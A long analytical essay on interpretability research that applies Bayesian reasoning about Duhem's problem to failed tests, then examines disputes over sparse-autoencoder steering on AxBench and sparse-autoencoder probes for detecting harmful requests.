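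Let $a$ be the probability that the implementation was adequate, judged before the test and independently of whether the method works. The chance of a failure $F$ if the method works is then

$$P(F \mid H) = 0.1a + 0.9(1-a)$$

and Bayes's theorem gives the probability of $H$ after the failure:

$$P(H \mid F) = \frac{0.6 \, P(F \mid H)}{0.6 \, P(F \mid H) + 0.4 \times 0.95}$$

The more the bank trusts the team's implementation, the more heavily 40 catches out of 100 count against the method. If the bank thinks the team had an even chance of implementing the method correctly, $a$ is 0.5 and $P(F \mid H)$ is also 0.5. The probability of $H$ then falls from 0.6 to 0.30/0.68, or about 0.44. If the bank is 95% sure the team implemented it correctly, $P(F \mid H)$ is only 0.14 and the probability of $H$ falls to 0.18.

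The failure also changes what the bank should think of the team. In the case where $a$ started at 0.5, the probability that the implementation was adequate becomes

$$P(A \mid F) = \frac{0.5 \,(0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.95)}{0.68} \approx 0.32$$

This is Collins's regress in numbers. The bank has learned nothing about the team's code, yet it now trusts the team less, purely because the team didn't find the effect. How much less depends on how strongly the observer believed in the effect to begin with:

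| Observer | $H$ before | $A$ before | $H$ after | $A$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, unsure of the team | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Bank, trusts the team | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Proponent, unsure of the team | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Sceptic, unsure of the team | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

Before the test, the proponent and the sceptic hold the same view of the team and agree on every probability of failure. Afterwards, the proponent is fairly sure that the team made a mistake, while the sceptic's opinion of the team has barely changed. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. But the proponent would be wrong to say that the result changes nothing because the team may have used the wrong layer, since the drop in the proponent's confidence in the method from 0.90 to 0.83 already allows for that possibility.

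The same calculation can include calibration. Suppose an adequate implementation passes a test on a known case 95% of the time and an inadequate one passes 20% of the time. If the team passes, the bank's confidence in the implementation rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and a failure on the fraud requests then lowers $H$ to 0.27 instead of 0.44. Collins worries that an inadequate implementation might pass the known case just as often as an adequate one, because the known case doesn't require whatever the disputed one does. If so, passing leaves the bank's confidence at 0.5, and a failure on the fraud requests still lowers $H$ only to 0.44.

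### Several failures, one mistake

Repeated trials can make up for unreliable teams. With $a$ at 0.5, each independent failure multiplies the odds on $H$ by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The bank starts with odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Three failures bring them to about 0.22, a probability of 0.18. Failures by three teams that each had an even chance of applying the method correctly therefore count for as much as a failure by one team that was almost certainly competent. Even the proponent who began at 0.9 would drop to 0.57 after three such failures and to about 0.01 after ten.

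The word "independent" carries a lot of weight here. It means that if the method works, one team's failure doesn't make another's any more likely. Three teams that download the same public code, with the same wrong layer as its default, break this condition. There is then one chance of a bad implementation instead of three, and the calculation becomes

$$P(FFF \mid H) = 0.5 \times 0.1^3 + 0.5 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.365$$

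The three failures now lower $H$ only to 0.39, not much below the 0.44 after a single failure. Ten teams with the same bug would lower it to 0.30, whereas ten independent failures would lower it to about 0.002. Counting negative papers without checking where their code came from can therefore make the estimate too low by a factor of more than a hundred.

Studies that share tools can easily share mistakes. Those that all take their sparse autoencoders from Gemma Scope, for example, inherit any flaws in its training. Weber's critics faced the same worry. They preferred a linear method of analysis, while Weber thought a nonlinear one was better at finding the waves, so all six failures might have come from the same mistake. The critics were right to respond by running his method on their own data. According to Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2017), the physicists Kafka and Schnupp also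 built an experiment as similar to Weber's as they could, because all the others differed from it in some way. Using a method of analysis close to Weber's, they found no hint of a signal either.

### Is this a fair way to divide it?

According to Critical Rationalism's *The Duhem Problem* (2018), the philosopher Jon Dorling pioneered this use of probability in a 1979 paper that took up questions left by Lakatos. In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982), Dorling says he and others have argued that probability theory puts rational limits on how scientists change their beliefs, even when the evidence bears on several hypotheses only as a group. As the third row of the table shows, a proponent with strong earlier evidence for a method can blame mainly the implementation without being dogmatic. But the proponent does need that evidence, because merely feeling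 90% sure gives the bank no reason to agree.

Critics of the approach attack it at roughly this point. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, Mayo argues that the calculation doesn't settle which hypothesis deserves the blame, and she questions what belief has to do with it. She thinks scientists often do solve Duhem's problem, by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. Hartmann (2024) considers the Bayesian approach a progressive one in the methodology of science, but doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed by Dorling's solution, and recalls that Mayo called it "Dorling's Homework Problem".

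Mayo is right that the table can't resolve the disagreement between the proponent and the sceptic, but the same arithmetic supports her remedy. Suppose the bank has an expert inspect the team's code after the first failure. If the expert finds it adequate, $H$ falls from 0.44 to 0.14. If the expert finds that the team botched it, $H$ rises to 0.59. An afternoon spent inspecting the code could therefore matter more than further argument about the result. Even if the company proves that the team botched the implementation, that objection alone only brings $H$ back to 0.59, just below its starting value of 0.6.

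In *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, Strevens objects that the standard calculation begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution. One of his worries is that an observation can affect belief in a hypothesis indirectly. His example is Newstein, a brilliant but controversial scientist who asserts a hypothesis and also predicts an observation, for reasons nobody else knows. If the prediction comes true, people trust Newstein more and so believe the hypothesis more, even if the observation has no other connection to it. The reverse could happen with the fraud probe. If the company's chief executive had publicly promised that it would win this test, the loss would make everything else the company says less credible, including $H$, for reasons unrelated to how blame is divided between the method and the implementation.

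Strevens's alternative leaves out such side effects and counts only the effect of learning that $H$ and $A$ are not both true:

$$P(H \mid \text{not both}) = \frac{P(H)\,\big(1 - P(A \mid H)\big)}{1 - P(H \text{ and } A)}$$

For the bank this gives 0.43 when $a$ is 0.5 and 0.07 when it is 0.95. The second number is well below the earlier 0.18 because the formula assumes that a working method never fails when applied correctly, whereas the earlier calculation allowed for bad luck. That allowance matters a good deal when tests are noisy. In both calculations, the more certain people are of the implementation, the more of the blame falls on the method.

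### Rescues that risk something

Lakatos's account of research programmes helps assess what a proponent does after blaming the implementation. He described a programme as a "hard core" of central claims surrounded by auxiliary assumptions, which scientists adjust to protect the core. He thought this reasonable as long as the adjustments were progressive, meaning that they predicted something new and some of the predictions came true. He called a programme degenerating if its adjustments only accounted for each failure after it happened.

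Astronomers have blamed stray orbits on unknown planets, as in Lakatos's example. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, calculations by Adams and Leverrier led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from predictions, and astronomers proposed a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the Sun. Vulcan did not exist, and the discrepancy had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity. Gershman (2019) notes that psychologists often treat this kind of resistance to contrary evidence as a flaw in human reasoning, although Neptune shows that it can also lead to discoveries. The Neptune and Vulcan proposals had the same form, so astronomers could tell which was right only by looking for the planets.

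Weber's attempts to rescue his results were better in this respect than his reputation suggests, because at least one made a new prediction, though it proved wrong. He proposed that a passing wave might release energy already stored in the bar, which would make the detector far more sensitive than his critics supposed. Ronald Drever and his collaborators tested this in two ways, as the Nautilus essay describes. For two months they fed their detector pulses too weak to register, and none became detectable. They also sent in trains of five equal pulses. If Weber was right, the first should use up much of the stored energy and come out larger than the last, but they saw no significant difference.

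A later defence ended less satisfactorily, because nobody tried to answer it. Critics had accused Weber of choosing his detection thresholds to make the signal look stronger, so in 1976 he published results over a range of thresholds and argued that the signal was there throughout. The essay takes the lack of response as a sign that he had lost all credibility on the subject. Ignoring him was probably a sensible use of the critics' time, but it didn't refute him. Proponents of an alignment technique should expect the same treatment after a few failed defences, even if the next one is sound.

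After one failure by a team with an even chance of competence, the bank gives $H$ a probability of 0.44. If the company just says that applying probes takes experience, that probability doesn't change. The company could instead name layer 20 and agree to a rerun that everyone is 95% sure will be adequate. Success would then raise the probability to 0.93 and failure would lower it to 0.10, so a company that believes its objection should want the rerun.

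A new prediction supports the probe only if it would probably fail were the probe no better than the filter. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, points out that Lakatos conceded that people can defend any hard core "progressively" by making new predictions. For example, the company could correctly predict that its probe will recognise invoices written in Portuguese at layer 20, but that wouldn't show whether the probe catches more fraud than the filter, which is what the bank asked.

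## Steering: were the wrong features chosen?

Wu and colleagues found that steering with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was far weaker than prompting. Arad and colleagues replied that many of the features in that test had little useful effect on the model's output, while Jørgensen and Hansen blamed the labels describing what each feature stood for. Both teams proposed a correction, reran the test and reported much higher scores. How strongly those scores support SAE steering depends on which changes produced them.

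### What AxBench measured

AxBench tests whether a method can steer a model towards any concept that someone can describe in words. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model (layers 10 and 20) and two in the 9-billion-parameter one (layers 20 and 31). The concepts were short descriptions of SAE features from the website Neuronpedia, mostly written by language models, so each concept came with its own feature. Typical examples are "Layout attributes in a UI design context" and "References to rental services and associated equipment".

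One concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". When asked to explain natural selection, the steered model called it "a resounding success" and praised the species for taking part. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave this answer 1 for the concept, 1 for relevance to the instruction and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2. With a prompt instead of steering, the model compared natural selection to a sculptor at work and scored 1.5.

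Most SAE results were much worse than that. On the 9-billion-parameter model, SAE steering averaged 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31, while prompting averaged 1.075 and 1.072. A handful of bad features can't explain the gap, because prompting's win rate over SAE steering in concept-by-concept comparisons was 97.6% at layer 20 and 99.1% at layer 31.

Wu and colleagues had also checked some obvious implementation objections in advance. Anthropic usually steers by *clamping*, which fixes a feature at a chosen value instead of adding to the activations. When Wu and colleagues tried clamping, it averaged 0.088 across the four places, about half the 0.165 for addition. They also reselected the features, using labelled examples to pick the one that best separated texts containing each concept from texts without it. These features were much better detectors, with an average AUC of 0.917 instead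 of 0.695, but they steered no better, averaging 0.157.

Even so, Wu and colleagues suggested one version of the objection themselves. They conceded that automatic labelling was partly to blame for the poor scores and wondered whether better labels would improve them.

### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues can explain why better detectors didn't steer better. They distinguish *input features*, which respond to certain words in the text, from *output features*, which make the model more likely to write certain words. A search for good detectors will tend to find input features, and amplifying them may have almost no effect.

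To tell the two apart, they first work out which words a feature ought to promote. They multiply its direction by the matrix that the model itself uses to turn final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary, a technique called the logit lens, and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens. They then give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turn the feature up strongly and look at what the model predicts next. Among the 20 tokens, let $\ell^*$ be the one that the model ranks highest, $r$ its rank and $p$ its probability. If the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the *output score* is

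$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

Gemma's vocabulary is so large that the bracketed term is close to 1 for any token the model is reasonably likely to produce. The output score is therefore roughly how much steering raises the probability of the most likely of the 20 words. The "hair" feature, which steered Gemma well at the right strength, has an output score of 0.808, compared with 0.000005 for the useless "primary" feature.

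A separate measure, the *input score*, is the fraction of a feature's top-activating tokens that are also among its 20 logit-lens tokens. It is 0.822 for "primary" and 0 for "hair". Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer and found that high input scores were typical in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third. Both scores tended to be low in between, and few features scored high on both.

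They first tested the output score by steering these sampled features on 50 sentence openings and counting how often any of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in the continuation. Without a filter, the average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text. It rose to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only features with output scores above 0.9, while discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The random control is good, but the test is partly circular because they used the same 20 tokens to filter the features and to measure whether steering worked. AxBench is a fairer test because its judge compares the text with a description someone else wrote.

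### Where the improvement came from

Arad and colleagues applied their filter to AxBench's 1,000 concepts for the 9-billion-parameter model. The table compares their scores with those Wu and colleagues reported for rival methods. LoRA and LoReFT are forms of fine-tuning that train relatively few parameters. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, is a steering method that learns from labelled examples.

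| Method | Source of the score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| LoReFT | Wu and colleagues | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

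Part of the rise from the first row to the third, which Arad and colleagues describe as nearly threefold, came from re-running the experiment before any filtering. The re-run accounted for 0.102 of the 0.355 points gained at layer 20 (29%) and 0.247 of the 0.330 gained at layer 31 (75%). Most of the improvement at layer 31 therefore did not come from selecting the right features.

Arad and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the higher unfiltered scores. They needed a new sample of instructions because Wu and colleagues hadn't released theirs, and a language model may be an unstable judge. Arad and colleagues' appendix lists other differences. They used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also matched instructions to concepts, so that a mathematical concept came with a maths problem, whereas Wu and colleagues took instructions from a general collection. Matching probably makes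 the concept easier to work into an answer. Arad and colleagues also chose each steering strength by counting concept words and measuring fluency instead of using the judge's ratings, which may have hurt the SAEs.

They also averaged the ratings in a different order. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each text and then averages over texts. Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over the five test texts first, and then took the harmonic mean of the averages. For the same ratings, their order can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, and it can raise it a lot. Suppose a feature ruins one answer by talking only about the concept, and has no effect on the other four:

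| Invented ratings | Text 1 | Texts 2 to 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Instruction | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Fluency | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every text has a zero among its ratings, so AxBench's rule gives each of them 0 and the feature 0 overall. The other rule gives

$$\frac{3}{1/0.4 + 1/1.6 + 1/2} \approx 0.83$$

even though the feature never once put the concept into a relevant answer. Nobody has published how much each change contributed. Jørgensen and Hansen, however, kept AxBench's order of averaging and an OpenAI judge, and when they steered with randomly chosen features under the original labels, their scores were close to those of Wu and colleagues. This suggests that the judge or the averaging, more than chance, raised the unfiltered scores in the other re-run.

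### What the filter leaves out

The rest of the improvement came from the filter, which didn't change any text. Each AxBench concept has one feature, so when a feature fails the filter, its concept drops out of the average. If half the concepts scored 0.546 and the other half 0.040, the average would be 0.293. Removing the lower-scoring half would raise the average to 0.546 without improving steering towards any concept. For a user who might want any of the 500 concepts, the relevant score at layer 20 is still 0.293.

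Arad and colleagues don't say how many concepts remained after filtering. In their earlier sample, which covered all layers, a threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60% of features, and the best AxBench scores come from a threshold of 0.1. Layer 20 is just under halfway through the 42-layer model, where they had found that output scores are usually low. The score of 0.546 may therefore describe only a small share of the concepts. The scores at layer 20 also don't rise steadily with the threshold. They fall from 0.373 at a threshold of 0.001 to 0.338 at 0.01, then rise sharply.

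The surviving concepts may also be easier for every method. A feature passes the filter if it strongly promotes a particular word, and a concept that can be captured in one word is probably easy to prompt for too. A fair comparison would score the other methods on the same surviving concepts with the same judge, but Arad and colleagues copied those methods' scores from Wu and colleagues. They conclude that SAEs beat all other steering methods at layer 31, with a score of 0.470 against 0.401 for ReFT-r1. However, the re-run alone raised the score of unfiltered SAEs at that layer by 0.247, and an equal increase would put ReFT-r1 at 0.648.

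They also say that filtered SAEs reach 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20. That percentage matches the comparison with LoRA (0.546/0.602 = 0.907). Filtered SAEs reach 87% of the performance of ReFT-r1, which is the best rival steering method in their table. The figure is 70% for LoReFT and 51% for prompting.

The filter is still useful. It needs no labelled examples, takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU, and can warn users in advance not to rely on a feature that won't work. It would be more useful if it could also pick a working feature from several candidates for the same concept, but the AxBench comparison doesn't test whether it can.

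Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner estimate of the filter's effect in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored them by AxBench's procedure, with and without the filter. Filtering raised the average score from 0.142 to 0.255 on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, from 0.133 to 0.233 on the 2-billion-parameter one, and from 0.171 to 0.292 on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B. The judge and the scoring rule stayed the same, so filtering accounts for the whole increase, a factor of about 1.7 to 1.8. The output score therefore identifies features that steer better, even in SAEs it wasn't developed on. However, the filtered averages leave out the rejected concepts, and all of them are far below AxBench's scores for prompting.

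Wang and colleagues also propose their own filter, which measures how much turning up a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token. It reached 0.289 on the larger Gemma model, 0.328 on the smaller one and 0.399 on Qwen. They report a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but that figure is the average difference between the two filters' percentage gains over the unfiltered scores. Measured directly against the output score, the gains are 41% on the smaller Gemma model, 37% on Qwen and 13% on the larger Gemma model, or about 30% on average. They also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best, which makes a new filter look better than it would on fresh concepts.

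### New labels from Stack Exchange

Arad and colleagues kept Neuronpedia's labels and threw out features. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels. They used posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They ran the posts through the 9-billion Gemma model and recorded the share of each post's tokens on which each feature was active. If that share exceeded a threshold, they counted the feature as predicting a tag. They then scored every pairing of a feature with a tag:

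$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of posts with the tag that the feature picks out, $FP$ is the number it picks out that lack the tag, and $FN$ is the number of tagged posts it misses. The weight $w$ depends on how common the tag is. With their settings, it is about 10 for a tag that appears on 1% of posts, so a false positive counts about ten times as much as a miss. A feature active on posts about every sport would therefore match "baseball" poorly. Finally, they dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs from each forum.

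They tuned this procedure only on layer 32 and seven of the forums, holding back layer 17 and the other four forums for the final test. Their charts show scores generally well above those of Wu and colleagues, and on several forums the scores matched the roughly 0.6 that AxBench reports for LoRA. Some of the successes are odd. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user about excessive drinking, which earned an overall score of 1.5. With a "China" feature, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave that answer full marks for the concept but 0 overall, because it ignored the question.

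Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on the new tags, whereas Arad and colleagues didn't rerun any competing method. Prompting also improved, perhaps because the model understands a tag like "baseball" better than a rambling automatic description, and it stayed ahead of SAE steering overall. SAE steering had nearly caught up on the concept rating, though, so the remaining gap must lie mainly in fluency and in following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a real product. They didn't rerun LoRA on the new tags, so SAEs may appear to come close to it only because the tags were easier.

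Their control is the best evidence in the dispute that the choice of features and labels matters. They steered with 100 random features under Neuronpedia's labels and got scores much like AxBench's, so the higher scores came from the new pairings of features and labels. The features their procedure had selected steered better than random ones even with their Neuronpedia labels restored, so some of the gain came from the features themselves rather than from better labels. Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference, but it should have done more harm if Arad and colleagues, whose filter it is, had identified the main fault. The choice between sparser and less sparse SAEs also made only a modest difference.

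Wu and colleagues had also used labelled examples to pick features that detect a concept well, but had gained nothing. The most likely explanation for the difference is that they had to find a feature for a given concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could search all the tags and features together and keep the best-matching pairs. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that an SAE contains features that steer well towards some recognisable topics, but someone who starts with a particular topic in mind may still find no good feature for it.

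The judge may also have underrated SAEs. When a "training" feature made the model draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, the judge gave the output 0 for the concept of training. A small trial with Danish undergraduates suggested that people would be more generous than the judge on some ratings, but found no clear evidence that the judge favours one method over another.

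### Did AxBench use one strength for every feature?

Jørgensen and Hansen also complain that Wu and colleagues chose a single steering strength and applied it to all features. This would be a serious tuning error, since features differ a good deal in how much strength they need, but according to AxBench's own text it didn't happen. Wu and colleagues report that they chose the strength separately "for every concept" and for each method, by the judge's overall score. They also multiplied each setting by the feature's own maximum activation, and they chart how the best setting varied.

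Jørgensen and Hansen did, however, tune more thoroughly than AxBench. AxBench chose among 14 strengths using five instructions, while Jørgensen and Hansen compared 20 strengths on 20 instructions, repeatedly splitting the instructions into one set for choosing the strength and another for scoring it. Their description suggests that they tuned their random Neuronpedia features the same way. If so, better tuning alone did little, because those features still scored about as poorly as in AxBench.

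### Later attempts to choose better features

Several papers from 2026 assume that the choice of features matters and look for better ways to choose them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that tests which texts activate a feature and which words the feature promotes. Where the agent could describe both reliably, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of features. For example, a feature might respond to cats but promote words like "cute" and "lovely". This supports the distinction between input and output features, and the agent also chose better features for AxBench than the output score did. But it used about 758,000 language-model tokens per feature, whereas the output score needs little more than one run of the steered model on a three-word prompt.

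Steering with one feature at a time may itself weaken the results. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) combines many features into one steering vector, ranking them by how differently they respond to good and bad example texts. The researchers kept the top 50 features, added 50 drawn at random from the next 100, and repeated this 32 times. Some of these mixtures beat the top 100. A few would probably do so by luck in 32 attempts, so this is weak evidence that the ranking is poor. Adding features that closely resemble the top-ranked ones gave steadier gains, mostly of a point or two. The largest gain was in making Llama-2-7B less toxic, where the success rate rose from 80.8% to 85.3%.

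The same experiments also show that combinations of SAE features can beat simpler steering on some tasks. On the toxicity task, an ordinary steering vector made from the same kind of examples succeeded only 67.9% of the time. But on Gemma-2-2B, in a task where the model's knowledge conflicts with the text it has been given, the ordinary vector did slightly better than every SAE method. These experiments didn't test prompting.

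In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) discarded features with little effect on the output, then turned up features related to refusal and recorded the smallest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. At layer 20 of the 9-billion Gemma model, 73 of 75 features reached that threshold within the range tested, compared with 54 of 100 at layer 36. Features with many close neighbours in the SAE's dictionary tended to need less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.546 at layer 20. This could help a practitioner decide which features to try first, but it doesn't predict the actual strength needed. The study also didn't measure side effects, such as whether the model starts refusing harmless requests.

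### The objection, premise by premise

Wu and colleagues followed the usual practice of the time when they steered with SAEs. The output score didn't exist when they ran their tests, and Arad and colleagues themselves say that researchers typically chose features by the texts that activate them. Wu and colleagues also thank Neel Nanda, one of the makers of Gemma Scope, for suggestions on choosing features. But researchers had already warned, including in an Anthropic study that Wu and colleagues cite, that what activates a feature may not match what it does to the output. So the objection has some force if applying SAEs correctly means doing the best that anyone could have done, but it fails as an accusation of carelessness. It is better understood as a discovery that the usual way of choosing SAE features was poor.

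The choice of features partly caused the failure. The filter's success on new SAEs and the random-feature control both support this. It is uncertain how much of the gap this choice explains, because each fix also changed which concepts were counted.

A better application exists, at least on Gemma 2. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried their procedure on Llama-3.1-8B but didn't manage to steer it well, so the procedure may not work as well on other models. The problem may not be Llama itself, because Khan and colleagues used different SAEs on the same model and found that all 300 features they selected raised refusals by the required amount. However, refusing is a much simpler behaviour than working a topic into an answer.

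The objection is weakest as a defense of the claim that AxBench tested. Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", and their scores do exceed those AxBench reported for simpler steering vectors. But prompting is the simplest baseline, and neither attempt to rescue SAE steering beats it. The negative result therefore holds in a narrower form. SAE steering works better than AxBench's results suggested, but prompting is still better for putting a known concept into a text.

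The output score is easy for its intended users to adopt, since its code is public and it needs no special data. The Stack Exchange procedure takes up to a day on a high-end processor for most forums, and it needs a large collection of labelled text. Requiring labels gives up part of the original appeal of SAEs, which was that they find concepts without them. Someone who has labelled examples could instead train ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues estimate costs less than one cent per concept. A user might still prefer steering to prompting where prompts are unreliable, for instance when an attacker is trying to get the model to ignore its instructions. Neither AxBench nor the two rebuttals tested that case.

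## Probing: was the technique given the wrong task?

The steering dispute was about which features the testers should have used. When sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lost to ordinary probes at recognising harmful requests, their defenders mostly objected to the task rather than the implementation. They argued that SAEs are for exploring models and that the testers had judged them as detectors. Rerunning the same test can't settle whether this objection is right, because that depends on what people had said SAEs were for and on whether SAEs do better at the job their defenders now recommend.

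### A test chosen to suit SAEs

Smith and colleagues had put much work into SAEs, including Gemma Scope, and in March 2025 they reported a test of whether that work was proving useful. They chose the task of recognising harmful requests of a kind absent from the probe's training data, because other people cared about it and SAEs might have an advantage on it.

The training set had 4,046 examples. Its harmful requests came from one public dataset, HarmBench, and its harmless ones from another, Alpaca. Some of the harmful requests were disguised with jailbreaks, such as a role-play script. Other requests looked harmful but were innocent, for instance because they asked the model only to count the words in a harmful request. The out-of-distribution set had another 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent disguises that the training set lacked. All the probes read layer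 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model.

The team scored each probe by its AUC (also written AUROC), which is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{harmful}} = s_{\text{harmless}})$$

A linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set, where it put roughly one pair in a thousand in the wrong order. The SAE probes were *sparse probes*, which use only a handful of SAE features instead of the full list of activations. A probe on a single feature couldn't fit the training set. A sparse probe with about 20 features matched the linear probe on familiar kinds of prompt but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

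The team had predicted the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidents of the training data and so should cope better with new prompts. They traced some of the loss to the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which is only approximate. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored almost the same as the original probe on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had evidently discarded information that mattered mainly when the prompts changed.

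### Four suspects

The team first suspected its SAEs' training data, which was ordinary web text formatted as user prompts. Further training on real chats closed only about half the gap, and adding the probes' own training prompts to the SAEs' training data made no significant difference. The team then offered four explanations for the remaining gap.

| Explanation | What it blames |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts | The method, or a vague definition of harmful intent |
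| The relevant concepts are simple, but the SAE learned them in a blurred form | The training of the SAE |
| Some of the relevant concepts are missing from the SAE's dictionary | The training of the SAE |
| Misleading patterns have features just as clear as the relevant ones | The way the probe picks its features |

Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these contributed. They saw the second and third as signs that nobody was yet good enough at training SAEs, and the first as a sign of a more fundamental problem. A vague definition seems the least likely cause, because the linear probe worked well with the same definition. The difference between bad training and a bad method matters less than it might seem to a company choosing a detector today. These SAEs came from one of the most experienced teams in the field, and if that team couldn't train a good enough one, an ordinary user probably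 couldn't either.

### The same contest on 113 datasets

A single task could happen to be a bad one for SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a similar comparison on 113 datasets, with tasks such as telling whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They tried conditions that make an ordinary probe hard to train, because they thought SAE features could help there. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. For eight tasks they also altered the test examples, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

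Their main safeguard was a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, a simulated practitioner trains five ordinary kinds of classifier, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and scores it on fresh test data. The practitioner then repeats this with SAE probes added to the options. Any rise in the test score shows how much adding the SAE probes helps. Because the practitioner chooses using validation data, nobody can pick an SAE probe for a lucky test score.

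With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. When data were scarce or unbalanced, adding SAEs brought no meaningful improvement at any setting. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are wrong or test examples are altered, so in those cases the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the standard linear probe. The SAE probe did no better with wrong labels and usually did worse on altered examples.

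Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones on one dataset. Their probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last token, where SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When Kantamneni's team tried the Anthropic approach on 60 datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose to 19.6%. But the SAE probes were now reading the whole prompt, while the ordinary probes still read one token. The team therefore built an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%. Much of the apparent advantage had come from reading more text. A proponent of SAEs could still point out that 8.7% is more than 2.2%, and that other refinements might raise it further. Kantamneni's team answered that baselines should be refined as much as SAEs are.

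Their follow-up work also helps to choose between the DeepMind team's four explanations. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", first in English and then in French translation. The best single feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. It represented some English words rather than a kind of room, which fits the second explanation. To test the fourth, the researchers had a language model rank features by relevance and dropped the doubtful ones. On two tasks this raised the AUC on altered examples by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes' AUC had fallen when the examples changed.

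The two studies are not fully independent, since they share two researchers and both rely mainly on Gemma Scope. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on a Llama model with another team's SAEs. They also compared eight SAE designs on the smaller Gemma model and found only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement in the newer ones. It is therefore hard to attribute the negative results to one faulty set of SAEs.

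### Was detection ever the point?

One commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues thought the comparison was unfair. If the examples are clean and labelled, a linear probe is close to optimal, since its training consists of finding the direction that best separates them. A sparse probe uses only part of the same information. It can do better only if the model's own concept of harm matches the one behind the labels, and the commenter saw no reason to expect that. The model might use a slightly different concept, which the commenter called "schmarmful" intent. An SAE that found this concept would be working as intended but would still do worse than the linear probe.

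Peng and colleagues generalise this into their distinction between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. They also point out that an SAE's version of the activations contains strictly less information than the original, so a probe trained on it starts at a disadvantage.

This argument explains why SAEs lost on familiar data, as expected. It works less well for unfamiliar data, because there a probe can gain by ignoring information. Smith and colleagues chose the task for that reason and wrote that they had expected SAEs to have an advantage. Anthropic had also reported an advantage for SAE probes before either negative result appeared. So detection was a use that proponents themselves had suggested for SAEs.

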